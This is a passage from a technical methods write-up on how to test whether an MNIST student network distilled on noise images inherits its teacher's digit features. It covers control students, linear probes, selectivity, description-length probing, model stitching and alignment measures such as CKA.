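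| Student of a shuffled-label teacher | give every training digit a random label | whether the teacher had to learn the digit classes |
| Student with re-drawn hidden layers | keep the two heads, draw new hidden weights | whether the gain depends on shared starting weights |

The student of an untrained teacher is harder to set up than it sounds. In the standard experiment, the teacher before training is identical to the student before distillation. Their auxiliary logits already agree on every noise image, so the loss and its gradient are zero and the student should stay where it is. This control would simply reproduce the initial network. (It's still worth checking the weights afterwards. Sarnthein and colleagues started students almost exactly at an untrained teacher and found that they moved a considerable distance anyway.)

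An untrained teacher with different random hidden layers avoids this problem, but the student then has to move much further than in the real experiment. A closer match would be a teacher that has moved as far as the real one in a meaningless direction. An experimenter can make one by randomly shuffling the entries of the change that digit training made to each of the teacher's hidden weight matrices, adding the result to the starting weights, and scaling the shuffled change until the student's loss at the start of distillation is about the same as in the real experiment.

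This control matters because distillation alone can improve a network, even when the teacher is untrained. When Sarnthein and colleagues trained students to copy untrained teachers on CIFAR10 images, probe accuracy rose from 36.55% in the VGG11 teacher to 51.98% in its student, although neither network was trained with labels. When they used Gaussian noise as the training inputs instead, the student never improved on its teacher when probed on real images, at any training set size they tried from 500 to 5 million inputs.

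The noise result makes it less likely that copying a network's outputs on noise is enough to raise probe accuracy. But the networks in that experiment were convolutional and copied a different kind of output on a harder dataset, so the MNIST version still needs its own control.

Sarnthein and colleagues also note that adapting to noise harms the probe's accuracy on clean images. If the same happens in the MNIST student, the probe gain could understate what the teacher passed on. In an invented example, the initial network scores 93%, the control student (taught by the meaningless teacher) 91% and the real student 93%. The probe gain is zero because the two points added by the teacher's digit training offset the two points lost by training on noise. Subtracting the control student's accuracy from the real student's would show the two-point benefit.

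For the shuffled-label teacher, each image must get its own random label. If the classes were only renamed consistently, so that every 3 counted as a 7, the task would be unchanged and the teacher would learn the same hidden features. A small network can't memorise many random labels in five passes, so this teacher's weights may end up closer to their starting values than the real teacher's. Its student could then be weaker just because the teacher's weights changed less. Training the shuffled-label teacher until its weights have moved about as far as the real teacher's makes the comparison fairer.

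Even so, this control may still show some gain. Sarnthein and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on random labels with heavy data augmentation learned useful features. If, for example, the student of a shuffled-label teacher shows half the real student's gain, that half presumably comes from the teacher's training on digit images, regardless of their labels.

For a student with re-drawn hidden layers, the gain should be measured from that student's own initial network rather than from the original starting weights, because two random layers of the same size can differ in probe accuracy by chance. Probing such a student would also help explain why transfer failed when Li and colleagues used different starting weights. The hidden layer may have acquired nothing from the teacher, or the only problem may have been that the class head didn't match. A probe gain above that of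 the control students would support the second explanation.

### Reading a two-point gain

In an invented example, the probe scores 93% on the initial network, 95% on the student and 98% on the teacher. The probe gain is 95 − 93 = 2 points. The teacher scores 5 points above the initial network, so the student has closed 2/5, or 40%, of the gap.

The test set has 10,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of

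√(0.95 · 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 points.

For the initial network's probe, the standard error is 0.26 points. If the two probes had been tested on different images, the standard error of the gain would be √(0.22² + 0.26²), or about 0.34 points. But they classify the same images, so it's more accurate to count the images on which only one of them is right. If only the student's probe is right on 400 images and only the initial network's is right on 200, the gain is (400 − 200)/10,000, or 2 points, with a standard error of about √600/10,000, or 0.24 points. The 95% interval is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points, far from zero.

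This interval applies to only one student. Another seed could give a different gain, just as class-head accuracy varied widely across Kitkana and Arora's seeds. Probe gain may vary less, since the probe doesn't depend on a random head, but no one appears to have measured how much it varies. If 20 seeds gave a mean gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the mean would be 1.5/√20, or 0.34 points, and the 95% interval about 1.3 to 2.7. Running more seeds would narrow this interval, but testing a single student on more images would not.

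The share of the gap is less reliable than the gain because it divides the gain by the gap, which is also uncertain. If the initial network had scored 97% and the teacher 98%, an error of a few tenths of a point in either score would change the share considerably. A share of 40% also doesn't mean that the student has 40% of the teacher's features, since two networks may reach similar probe accuracy while encoding digits quite differently. Finding out whether they share an encoding requires fitting a probe on the teacher and applying it to the student without refitting.

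### Control tasks and selectivity

Because a probe is trained on labels, it could reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, with little help from the layer it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, an early language model, produces for each word in a sentence.

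The control task used for comparison gives each distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. The word keeps that label wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was almost no better at tagging but much better at memorising arbitrary labels, which is a good reason to keep the digit probe linear too.

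Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends selectivity as a check on probe accuracy and treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That inference would be too strong for the digit student, because the untrained network could easily have high selectivity too. A linear probe can decode real digits from random layers but can't learn arbitrary labels for 50,000 images. Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as a complement to baselines from random networks.

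Their control task also doesn't carry over directly to MNIST. Words recur, so a probe that memorises a word's label can reuse it in new sentences, whereas each MNIST image occurs only once. If every image had a random label, any probe would score about 10% on the test set, and selectivity would be ordinary accuracy minus about 10 points.

A variant in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a more useful control. The paper uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can use position but nothing else. At the layers the paper focuses on,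 the real probes score higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

In MNIST, the amount of ink could play the role of position. A 1 usually has fewer bright pixels than a 0, and distillation on noise might well change how strongly the hidden layer responds to overall brightness. One control is to sort the images into narrow brightness groups and shuffle the digit labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that faint images are often 1s. If its accuracy rises as much from the initial network to the student as the real probe's does, brightness may explain the real probe's entire gain. As in the chain-of-thought paper, the control probe should use the λ chosen for the real probe.

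Two papers give reasons not to treat selectivity as a property of the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the original control tasks are too unlike language. In a control task the word "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model memorises the labels and guesses the most common one for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading control result. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the representation.

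Hewitt and Liang's results support that doubt. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). The gain in selectivity came entirely from lower accuracy on the control task, perhaps because individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. Similarly, distillation could raise a student's selectivity merely by making brightness harder to recover from its hidden layer. Reporting both accuracies as well as selectivity is therefore important.

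### Fewer labels, fewer directions

With 50,000 labelled images, a probe can detect even faint digit differences in the hidden layer, because variation unrelated to digits averages out. The probe then scores so well on the initial network that it can score only slightly better on the student. Fitting the probe on fewer labelled images makes the test harder.

One option is to fit the probe with fewer labels. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes were more selective when fitted on about 10% or 1% of their sentences, and they cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman that used small training sets to distinguish trained networks from random ones. For the digit student, one could fit the probe to 100 images, ten of each digit, and test it on the usual 10,000. If distillation has made digit differences larger relative to other variation, the probe should need fewer examples to find them.

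Results from so few images depend heavily on which ones are drawn. Repeating the fit with perhaps 50 random draws, and using the same draws for every network, removes much of this noise. The choice of λ also becomes critical, because a linear probe with 256 activations and a bias can generally fit any labelling of up to 257 images, and only the penalty keeps it from memorising them. One can choose λ by cross-validation within the 100 images, fitting on some and checking on the rest. Using the 10,000 validation images for this would use labels that the test is meant to withhold.

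Suppose probes on both networks reach 93% accuracy with 50,000 labels, but with 100 labels the probe on the initial network reaches 70% and the one on the student 78%. The probes trained on 50,000 labels show no gain, even though distillation has made the digits easier to learn from the hidden layer. Reporting accuracy at several label counts, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000, would show where the networks differ.

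The other way is to restrict the directions the probe can use. Hewitt and Liang did this by writing W as a product of two smaller matrices, W = L R. For digits, R would have r rows of 256 weights and L would have ten rows of r weights, so the probe would reduce the activations to r numbers and classify from those. In their experiment, limiting the linear probe to ten numbers lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.0%, while control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. A digit probe has only ten rows, so r would have to be below 10 to restrict it. For a student with three auxiliary logits, values of r from 1 to 3 would be a natural choice.

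A probe can also be limited to directions fixed in advance. The rows of the auxiliary head are an obvious choice, because distillation pushes the student's activations mainly along them. For every network, the probe's three inputs are the dot products of the 256 activations with the three rows at their starting values, so it has only 40 weights and biases. The initial network should do much worse with these three inputs than with all 256 activations, which leaves more room for a gain to show.

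The directions must not depend on the test labels. If an experimenter tries many sets of three directions and reports the set on which the student does best, some of the apparent gain will come from the search. A gain along the auxiliary rows also doesn't show that the student's class head uses those directions. Testing that requires an intervention.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy and the number of labels it needs into one measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send for Bob to recover the labels. If a model gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction needs almost no bits, while a uniform guess among ten digits needs log₂ 10,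 or 3.32 bits.

Bob also needs the probe, and the online code gives it to him without sending any weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at 3.32 bits each. Both then fit the same probe to those labels, and she uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They refit on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ 10 − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

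where the sum runs over the remaining labels and each p comes from the probe fitted to the blocks before it. A layer from which the probe learns quickly gives a shorter code.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors were random. On one part-of-speech task, the probe scored 97.8% on the trained model's first layer and 95.7% on the random model's. The code length was 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 bits for the random one, over 50% more. A small difference in accuracy can therefore accompany a large difference in how easily a probe learns the task.

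They also found that description length was more stable than accuracy. At ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher on Hewitt and Liang's control task than on the real task in eight of ten probe settings, but description length was greater for the control task in all ten. This advantage may be smaller for the digit student. The ELMo probes had one or two hidden layers, while a linear probe with a fixed penalty has fewer settings to vary and doesn't depend on its random starting weights.

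For digits, the total code length can hide the difference that matters. Voita and Titov's first blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of the data, or 50, 100, 200 and 400 of 50,000 images. Suppose the code lengths per label are as follows, again with invented numbers and all later blocks merged into one row.

| Images | Initial network, bits per label | Student, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
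| 51–100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 101–200 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 401–50,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Over the first 400 images, the code length is 636 bits for the initial network and 456 for the student, which is 28% less. Over all 50,000 images, the totals are 15,516 and 15,336, a difference of only about 1%, because the last row adds 14,880 bits to each. If distillation mainly helps a probe that has few labels, the code length for the first few hundred images will show this much more clearly than the total.

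Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The two codes agreed in their experiments, but Voita and Titov mention earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which the variational code compressed much worse than the online one. The online code is also easier to add to the procedure above, because it only requires fitting the same logistic regression to growing sets of images.

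## Reading the student's activations with the teacher's classifier

A newly trained probe adapts to whatever directions the digits occupy. Applying the same arbitrary rotation to all of a student's activations would leave a new probe about as accurate as before, but the teacher's class head would drop to roughly chance. The class head can therefore test whether student and teacher encode digits in the same way, which a new probe can't do. The head's weights were fixed beforehand, so it works only if the digits lie along the directions it already uses.

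The options below run from the least to the most adaptable.

- The student's own class head still has its random starting weights. Nothing about it adapts to the student.
- The teacher's trained class head, or a probe fitted to the teacher's activations, has weights shaped by digit labels but not by the student.
- A linear map can carry the student's activations into the teacher's layer, where the teacher's class head takes over. The map has 65,792 weights and biases, all fitted to the student. This is called model stitching.

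### The class-head condition

The usual measure of subliminal learning, the student's test accuracy, is the first of these readouts. Brockers and colleagues give two conditions that together make it high. On digits, the student's hidden activations must be close to the teacher's. The student's class head must also be close to the teacher's class head as it stands after training:

C_S ≈ C_T (final).

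The second condition is less obvious than it seems, because the student has the head the teacher started with, while the teacher's head trains for five passes through the data. Accuracy above chance only requires the two networks' activations to agree in some part of the hidden space that affects the student's class logits.

One can check the second condition without training a student by applying the starting class head to the trained teacher's activations on test digits. This gives the accuracy a student would have if it copied the teacher's hidden layer exactly. If that accuracy is close to the teacher's own, the change in the head has little effect on accuracy. The same check could help explain why Chauhan's students fell to 10% when the teacher's learning rate rose tenfold. If the starting head still classified that teacher's activations well, drift in the class head could not be the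 cause.

### Why a random class head averages 10%

When the student and teacher have unrelated class heads, even a perfect copy of the hidden layer doesn't help on average. Brockers and colleagues prove this with a short argument about permutations.

Fix the student's hidden layer and draw a class head at random, each weight independently. Reordering the ten rows of the head, along with their biases, gives another head that was equally likely to come up. So each head can be grouped with all 10! of its reorderings. For any one image, some row produces the largest logit, and reordering changes only which digit that row stands for. It stands for the correct digit in 9! of the orderings, so the share of correct answers is

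9! / 10! = 1/10.

This holds for every image, so the average accuracy over random heads is exactly 10%, or 1/n with n classes, regardless of the quality of the hidden layer.

Single heads can do much better. For the idealised student whose hidden layer sends all images of a digit to one point, Brockers and colleagues treat the head's answers as a random permutation of the ten digits, so if k digits happen to keep their correct names, accuracy is k/10. For a random permutation, k is 0 or 1 about 74% of the time, 2 about 18% of the time, and 3 or more about 8% of the time. Roughly one student in four would score 20% or higher by luck. (A real random head can also give two points the same name, but this hardly changes the odds.)

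The usual standard error for 10,000 test images is 0.3 points, but in the idealised case the standard deviation between heads is 10 points, so the standard error is far too small for judging whether one student beats chance. A better test uses the student's confusion matrix, the ten-by-ten table that counts how often the student gave each answer to each digit. Reordering the head's rows only reorders the answers, so one can compute the accuracy for thousands of reorderings from this table. If the real order beats nearly all of them, luck is an unlikely explanation. In Kitkana and Arora's 100 runs the mean was far too high for luck, but their weakest student, at 26%, might not have been convincing by itself.

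The same table shows which reordering gives the highest accuracy. If a student scores 11% with its real head and 60% with the best reordering, its head separates many of the digits but mislabels them. The initial network's accuracy should also be measured with its best reordering, because picking the best of 3.6 million orderings will raise it too.

### Why the teacher's class head keeps its direction

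For the standard student to succeed, five passes of training must leave the teacher's class head pointing roughly where it started. Brockers and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients for the head and for the hidden layer. Write cₖ for row k of the class head, pₖ for the probability that the teacher assigns to digit k, and yₖ for 1 if the image shows a k and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent then gives

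change in cₖ ∝ Σ (yₖ − pₖ) · h(x), summed over images,

push on h(x) ∝ Σ (yₖ − pₖ) · cₖ, summed over digits.

At the start every pₖ is about 0.1. Row k moves towards the average activations of its own digit and away from the average of the others. If those averages are nearly equal, as Brockers and colleagues assume for a random network, the two parts cancel and the row barely moves. Training, however, immediately pushes each image's activations strongly towards the row for the correct digit, so the digits spread out along the existing rows. By the time the averages differ enough to move the head, the average for each digit lies mostly along its own row, so the row gets longer without turning much. Longer rows scale up the logits, which has little effect on the student's answer, because that is the digit with the largest logit.

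The starting assumption is too strong for MNIST. Brockers and colleagues' experiment with frozen random layers shows that such layers already separate digits fairly well, so the head receives a useful signal from the first step. Their argument requires only that the hidden layer respond faster than the head, which seems to hold at ordinary widths.

It holds less well in very narrow or very wide layers. In a very narrow layer, random rows are not close to perpendicular, because their typical cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.06 for 256 units but 0.35 for 8. Training then has to rotate overlapping rows away from each other. In a very wide layer, gradient noise rotates the rows, and the random activations are so easy to separate that the head can learn much of the task by itself. Brockers and colleagues expect problems beyond roughly 1,000 units, though the exact width depends on the data and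 the training.

Their measurements also show that the teacher's class head ends training further from its initial weights as the layer widens, but this explains only a small part of the student's decline in wide networks. The decline was still severe when they froze only the teacher's class head, because the student's auxiliary head could still drift, and some decline remained even when they froze both heads.

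An experimenter can keep the student's and teacher's class heads identical by freezing the head while the teacher trains, as Brockers and colleagues did for the student that reached 96.82%. A low score must then come from the hidden layer.

### How much mismatch a student can tolerate

To estimate the cost of a mismatched head, Brockers and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ to every weight of the class head. Each logit then picks up noise with variance dVδ², where d is the width of the layer and V the mean squared activation. An answer flips when this noise outweighs the margin, the gap between the correct logit and its closest rival. If the margin has mean μ and variance σ² across images, and is roughly Gaussian, then

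accuracy ≈ Φ( μ / √(σ² + 2dVδ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a network with error rate α and well-calibrated probabilities, they set μ = ln(1/α − 1). The value of σ follows, because the formula has to return 1 − α when δ is zero.

For example, in a network with 97% accuracy, 256 units and V = 1, μ is 3.48 and σ is 1.85. Noise of 0.03 per weight lowers accuracy to 96.1%, 0.06 to 93.5%, and 0.12 to 85.5%. The first doubling roughly quadruples the drop in accuracy, from 0.9 to 3.5 points, because δ is squared in the formula. The head's starting weights are drawn between −0.0625 and 0.0625, so a random error that is fairly large compared with them lowers accuracy only modestly.

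The formula includes only the correct digit and one rival. Under very strong noise, the accuracy it predicts levels off at 50%, while the true accuracy for ten classes would be 10%, so it's usable only for small errors. Drift during training also isn't independent noise, and could do more or less harm than the same amount of independent noise.

In their experiments, adding noise to the student's class head before distillation steadily lowered its accuracy. Distillation could not repair this damage, but it partly repaired a noisy auxiliary head. When they added noise to class heads after training, more accurate networks tolerated more of it, as the formula predicts for small δ.

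### The teacher's class head on the student's activations

The student's own class head can fail even when the hidden layer has learned a great deal. Applying the teacher's trained head to the student avoids this problem:

transferred logits = C_T · h_S(x) + c_T.

Applying the teacher's classifier to the student's activations takes one matrix multiplication and no fitting, but no one seems to have published the result for the standard student. The baseline is the same classifier's accuracy on the initial network, which may not be at the chance level of 10%. The teacher started from the same random layer, so its classifier may have learned to use digit differences already present there. If accuracy rises from, say, 30% on the initial network to 70% on the student (invented numbers), distillation made the student's encoding more like the teacher's, whereas equal accuracy on both would show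 no such change.

A high score means that the digits lie along directions the teacher's classifier uses. The student may not use those directions, because its answers come from a different head.

A low score may mean that the student has no additional digit information, or that it encodes this information in different directions from the teacher. A probe gain would suggest the second explanation. The score could also be low because the student's activations have shifted by a constant amount. For example, if training on noise added the same vector to the activations of every digit, and that vector raised the teacher's logit for 8 by five units, the transferred head would classify almost every digit as an 8. A fresh probe would correct for the shift through its biases. Subtracting the student's mean activations over unlabelled digits and adding the teacher's would test for such a shift. If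 accuracy recovers, the student uses the same directions as the teacher and its activations are only offset.

A probe fitted to the teacher's activations works the same way, but it may pick up digit differences that the teacher's own class head ignores. Its score on the student also depends on how the experimenter standardises the activations. Using the teacher's means and standard deviations is the stricter test, because using the student's own corrects for shifts and changes of scale. Comparing the two scores shows how much those changes affect the result.

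Applying the teacher's head to the student could settle some open cases. Brockers and colleagues' student with a re-drawn class head has the same hidden layer as an otherwise identical student with the matching head, so the teacher's head would score equally well on both. The result is harder to predict for Li and colleagues' student that had different starting weights and scored 9.52%. If its auxiliary head also differed, Brockers and colleagues' theory implies that the student learned a randomly rotated version of the teacher's representation. The teacher's head should then fail too, even if a newly trained probe showed a gain.

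### Probe gain against class-head accuracy

Because the probe and the student's class head respond to different things, their results can combine in four ways.

| | Class head above chance | Class head at chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe gain** | Distillation made digits easier to decode, and the class head can use at least part of the digit information. Probable example: the student of Brockers and colleagues that scored 96.82%. | The hidden layer improved, but the class head doesn't match it. Example: a student with a re-drawn class head, if its twin with the matching head shows a gain. |
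| **No probe gain** | Distillation moved existing digit differences into directions that affect the class head. Invented example: the probe scores 93% before and after, while the class head goes from 10% to 55%. | There is no sign of transfer. Example: the student of Li and colleagues with a frozen hidden layer, which scored 8.37%. |

The conclusion about the last example is certain without a probe, since the hidden layer never changed. The conclusion about the 96.82% student is only probable, but class-head accuracy helps there. A well-fitted probe should score at least as high as the class head, so if a probe on the initial network scores below 96.82%, that student must have a probe gain. This reasoning doesn't help with a standard student at 55%, because a probe on the initial network almost certainly scores above 55%.

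It's worth repeating the probe with a few hundred labels before placing a student in the bottom row, because a gain may not show with the full set. If a student in the bottom-left cell scores higher with the transferred head than the initial network does, its existing digit differences have moved towards the teacher's directions as well as the class head's.

### Stitching the student to the teacher

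If the student encodes digits in a rotated or stretched version of the teacher's layer, a linear map could undo the difference. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this idea in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a general method for comparing networks. The method joins the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers.

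Bansal and colleagues could join image classifiers trained from different random weights at any layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. They argue that this penalty has advantages over CKA because it ignores activations irrelevant to the task and is measured in points of accuracy. To check that the trainable layer joining the networks wasn't learning the task itself, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

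At the digit student's penultimate layer, the method breaks down. Only the teacher's class head remains above the stitch, so with a map S and bias b the stitched logits are

C_T · (S · h_S(x) + b) + c_T = (C_T S) · h_S(x) + a constant.

If the ten rows of C_T are linearly independent, S can be chosen to make C_T S equal any ten-by-256 matrix. A stitch fitted to digit labels can therefore reproduce any linear probe, so the result contains nothing specific to the teacher. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning by the stitch. Here that control would score about as well as a probe on the initial network, and subtracting its score would give the probe gain again. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty with this control because random layers separate photographs poorly, but they separate handwritten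 digits less poorly.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a stitched network can score well even when the first network was never trained on digits. They trained one network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a classifier of grey handwritten digits, fitting and testing the stitch on the colour patches. The digit classifier had scored 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried. Stitching also worked when they replaced the colour network with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class. In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself while shifting every label by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. Particularly at later layers, the stitched network learned the shifted labels about as well as the original had learned the correct ones.

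Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the classes form well-separated clusters, regardless of what information separates them. When they increased the noise around the random clusters, accuracy fell. They add that a failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a good map. This ambiguity disappears at the penultimate layer, where fitting the map is a convex problem, but a successful stitch can still be misleading.

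Earlier work had raised similar doubts. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected the stitch was producing activations quite unlike the ones it replaced. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether a layer would score as most similar to itself when similarity was measured by stitching. With stitches fitted to labels, this happened for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 networks and 24% in small vision transformers.

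Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the map to the activations instead, which they call direct matching. For the digit student, this means choosing S and b to minimise the average of

‖S · h_S(x) + b − h_T(x)‖

over a set of images, without labels, and then applying the teacher's class head. In their experiments direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that it can be too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that the following layers ignore.

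Fitting a map from the student's activations to the teacher's may still be too lenient a test for this student. The trained teacher's activations differ strongly from digit to digit, so a map fitted to them on images of handwritten digits learns the classes much as if it had the labels. Even the initial network could score well this way. Fitting the map to the teacher's class logits would have the same drawback.

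To avoid this, the experimenter can fit the map on noise images and test it on digits, so that the map has no digit examples to learn from. The same procedure can be applied to the initial network for comparison. A clear advantage for the student would mean that its digit encoding matches the teacher's up to a linear change that can be learned from noise alone. If the student showed no advantage, the encodings might differ, or the map might have failed to carry over from noise to digits, because digit activations can vary in directions where noise activations barely vary.

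## Measuring how closely student and teacher activations align

Alignment measures take the activations of two networks on the same images and return one number for how similar those activations are. They need no classifier, so they don't rely on the teacher's class head, which depends on only a few directions in the hidden layer, or on a model-stitching map, which can be so flexible that almost any layer passes the test. For this student, the number is easy to misread because student and teacher began as the same network.

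### Four measures and what they ignore

Both networks process the same n images, and their activations go in two tables, X for the student and Y for the teacher, with one row per image and one column per hidden unit. Subtracting each column's mean ensures that adding a constant vector to all of a network's activations has no effect.

Per-image cosine similarity compares the two vectors for a single image and then averages over images:

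cos(x) = h_S(x) · h_T(x) / (‖h_S(x)‖ ‖h_T(x)‖).

The score depends on the directions of the vectors but not their lengths, so rotating the student's layer, or just renumbering its units, changes the score. Subtracting the column means is especially important here because ReLU activations are never negative. Without that step, two unrelated random layers would have a cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32.

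Linear CKA comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX are proportional to the covariances between the teacher's units and the student's. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing images instead of units. The table XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of images in the student's layer, YYᵀ does the same for the teacher, and CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables. A rotation leaves all the dot products as they were, so it doesn't affect CKA. Neither does multiplying a whole layer by a constant.

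Procrustes distance rotates or reflects the student's layer to fit the teacher's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*.

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, cites a 1966 paper by Peter Schönemann for the solution. If X and Y are each scaled first so that the squared entries sum to 1, d² lies between 0 and 2.

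Subspace overlap compares only selected directions. Choose k directions in each network, for example those that best separate the digits, and write them as the perpendicular unit columns of two matrices U and V. Then

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 256-unit layer have an overlap of about 9/256, or 3.5%. The amount of variation along each chosen direction makes no difference.

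A related measure, the mean squared canonical correlation, works even if individual units in the student don't correspond to units in the teacher. Each hidden unit produces a list of n activations, one per image, and a layer's 256 lists span a subspace of n-dimensional space. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures the overlap between the student's subspace and the teacher's.

| Measure | Unchanged by | Changed by |
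|---|---|---|
| Per-image cosine | rescaling a centred vector | rotating the layer, renumbering its units |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall rescaling | stretching some directions more than others |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | rotation, overall rescaling | stretching some directions more than others |
| Overlap of k directions | the amount of variation along them | rotating the layer |
| CCA | any invertible linear map | losing or replacing a direction |

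CCA is unaffected by the same transformations as a newly fitted linear probe with no penalty on large weights. Rotating the student's activations, however, can change both their cosine similarity to the teacher's and the class head's predictions. A student could therefore have perfect CCA or CKA with its teacher and still classify at chance.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore rotation but not every invertible linear map. They prove that any measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to all layers with at least as many units as there are images, assuming the activations have full rank. For a layer of 256 units, this would be a problem with 100 images but not with 10,000 test images. They also argue that stretching a layer matters because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and because networks trained from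 different random weights have similar large principal components. A measure that ignores stretching would score two networks that match only in their large components the same as two that match only in their small ones.

### Choosing a measure for the starting weights

In the standard experiment, unit 17 of the student and unit 17 of the teacher start out identical, and both networks' heads initially apply the same weights to them. Cosine and subspace overlap suit this case because, like the class head, they depend on the units corresponding. CKA is a useful addition because if it rises during distillation but cosine doesn't, the student may have acquired the teacher's arrangement of images in a rotated form.

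Re-drawing the hidden layers removes this correspondence at the start of training. If the student and teacher still share heads, distillation restores it along the auxiliary head's rows, so one can project both networks' activations onto the span of those rows and compute the cosine there. In the student that Brockers and colleagues trained with 500 auxiliary logits, the rows span the whole 256-unit layer, so cosine over all units makes sense even though the starting weights were unrelated. If the heads are re-drawn too, only CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA are appropriate.

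### How many images to use

Even two unrelated layers have a CKA above zero when the number of images is small. If each layer varies equally in p directions, their expected CKA with n images is roughly p/(n + p). For 256 directions, that is 0.72 with 100 images, 0.20 with 1,000 and 0.025 with 10,000. Trained layers vary mostly in a few directions, so the bias is usually smaller. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that reduces the bias by zeroing the diagonals of the image-to-image tables, where each image is compared with itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also addresses the bias.

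*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA were stable with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the same number as in the MNIST test set. A version that gives most weight to pairs of very similar images needed 30,000.

Almost any two networks will show significant alignment in a simple test that shuffles the order of the images in one of them. Both networks process the same pixels, so even an untrained one arranges the images somewhat as the teacher does. It is more useful to subtract the initial network's alignment with the teacher from the student's, and to repeat this over many seeds.

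### Alignment before any learning

Suppose that an image's activation vector in the initial network has length 10. Training adds a change of length 3 in the teacher and another of length 3 in the student, with all three vectors perpendicular to each other. (The numbers are invented.) The dot product of the two final vectors is 100 and each has a squared length of 109, so their cosine is

100 / 109 = 0.92.

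The two networks have learned nothing in common, and the whole score comes from the weights they started with. To remove this effect, subtract the initial network's activations and compare the activation changes:

cos Δ(x) = Δh_S(x) · Δh_T(x) / (‖Δh_S(x)‖ ‖Δh_T(x)‖).

This is 0 in the example. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude. The control student whose teacher moved in a meaningless direction is a stricter baseline, because training on noise might change all students in some common way.

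Activation changes can also agree for a reason unrelated to digits. Suppose distillation and digit training add the same vector of length 4 to every image's activations. Each also adds a vector of length 2 that varies with the image and is perpendicular to both the shared vector and the other network's varying vector. The cosine of the changes is 16/20, or 0.80, yet the shared vector can't distinguish one digit from another. Subtracting each network's average change over all images reduces the cosine to 0.

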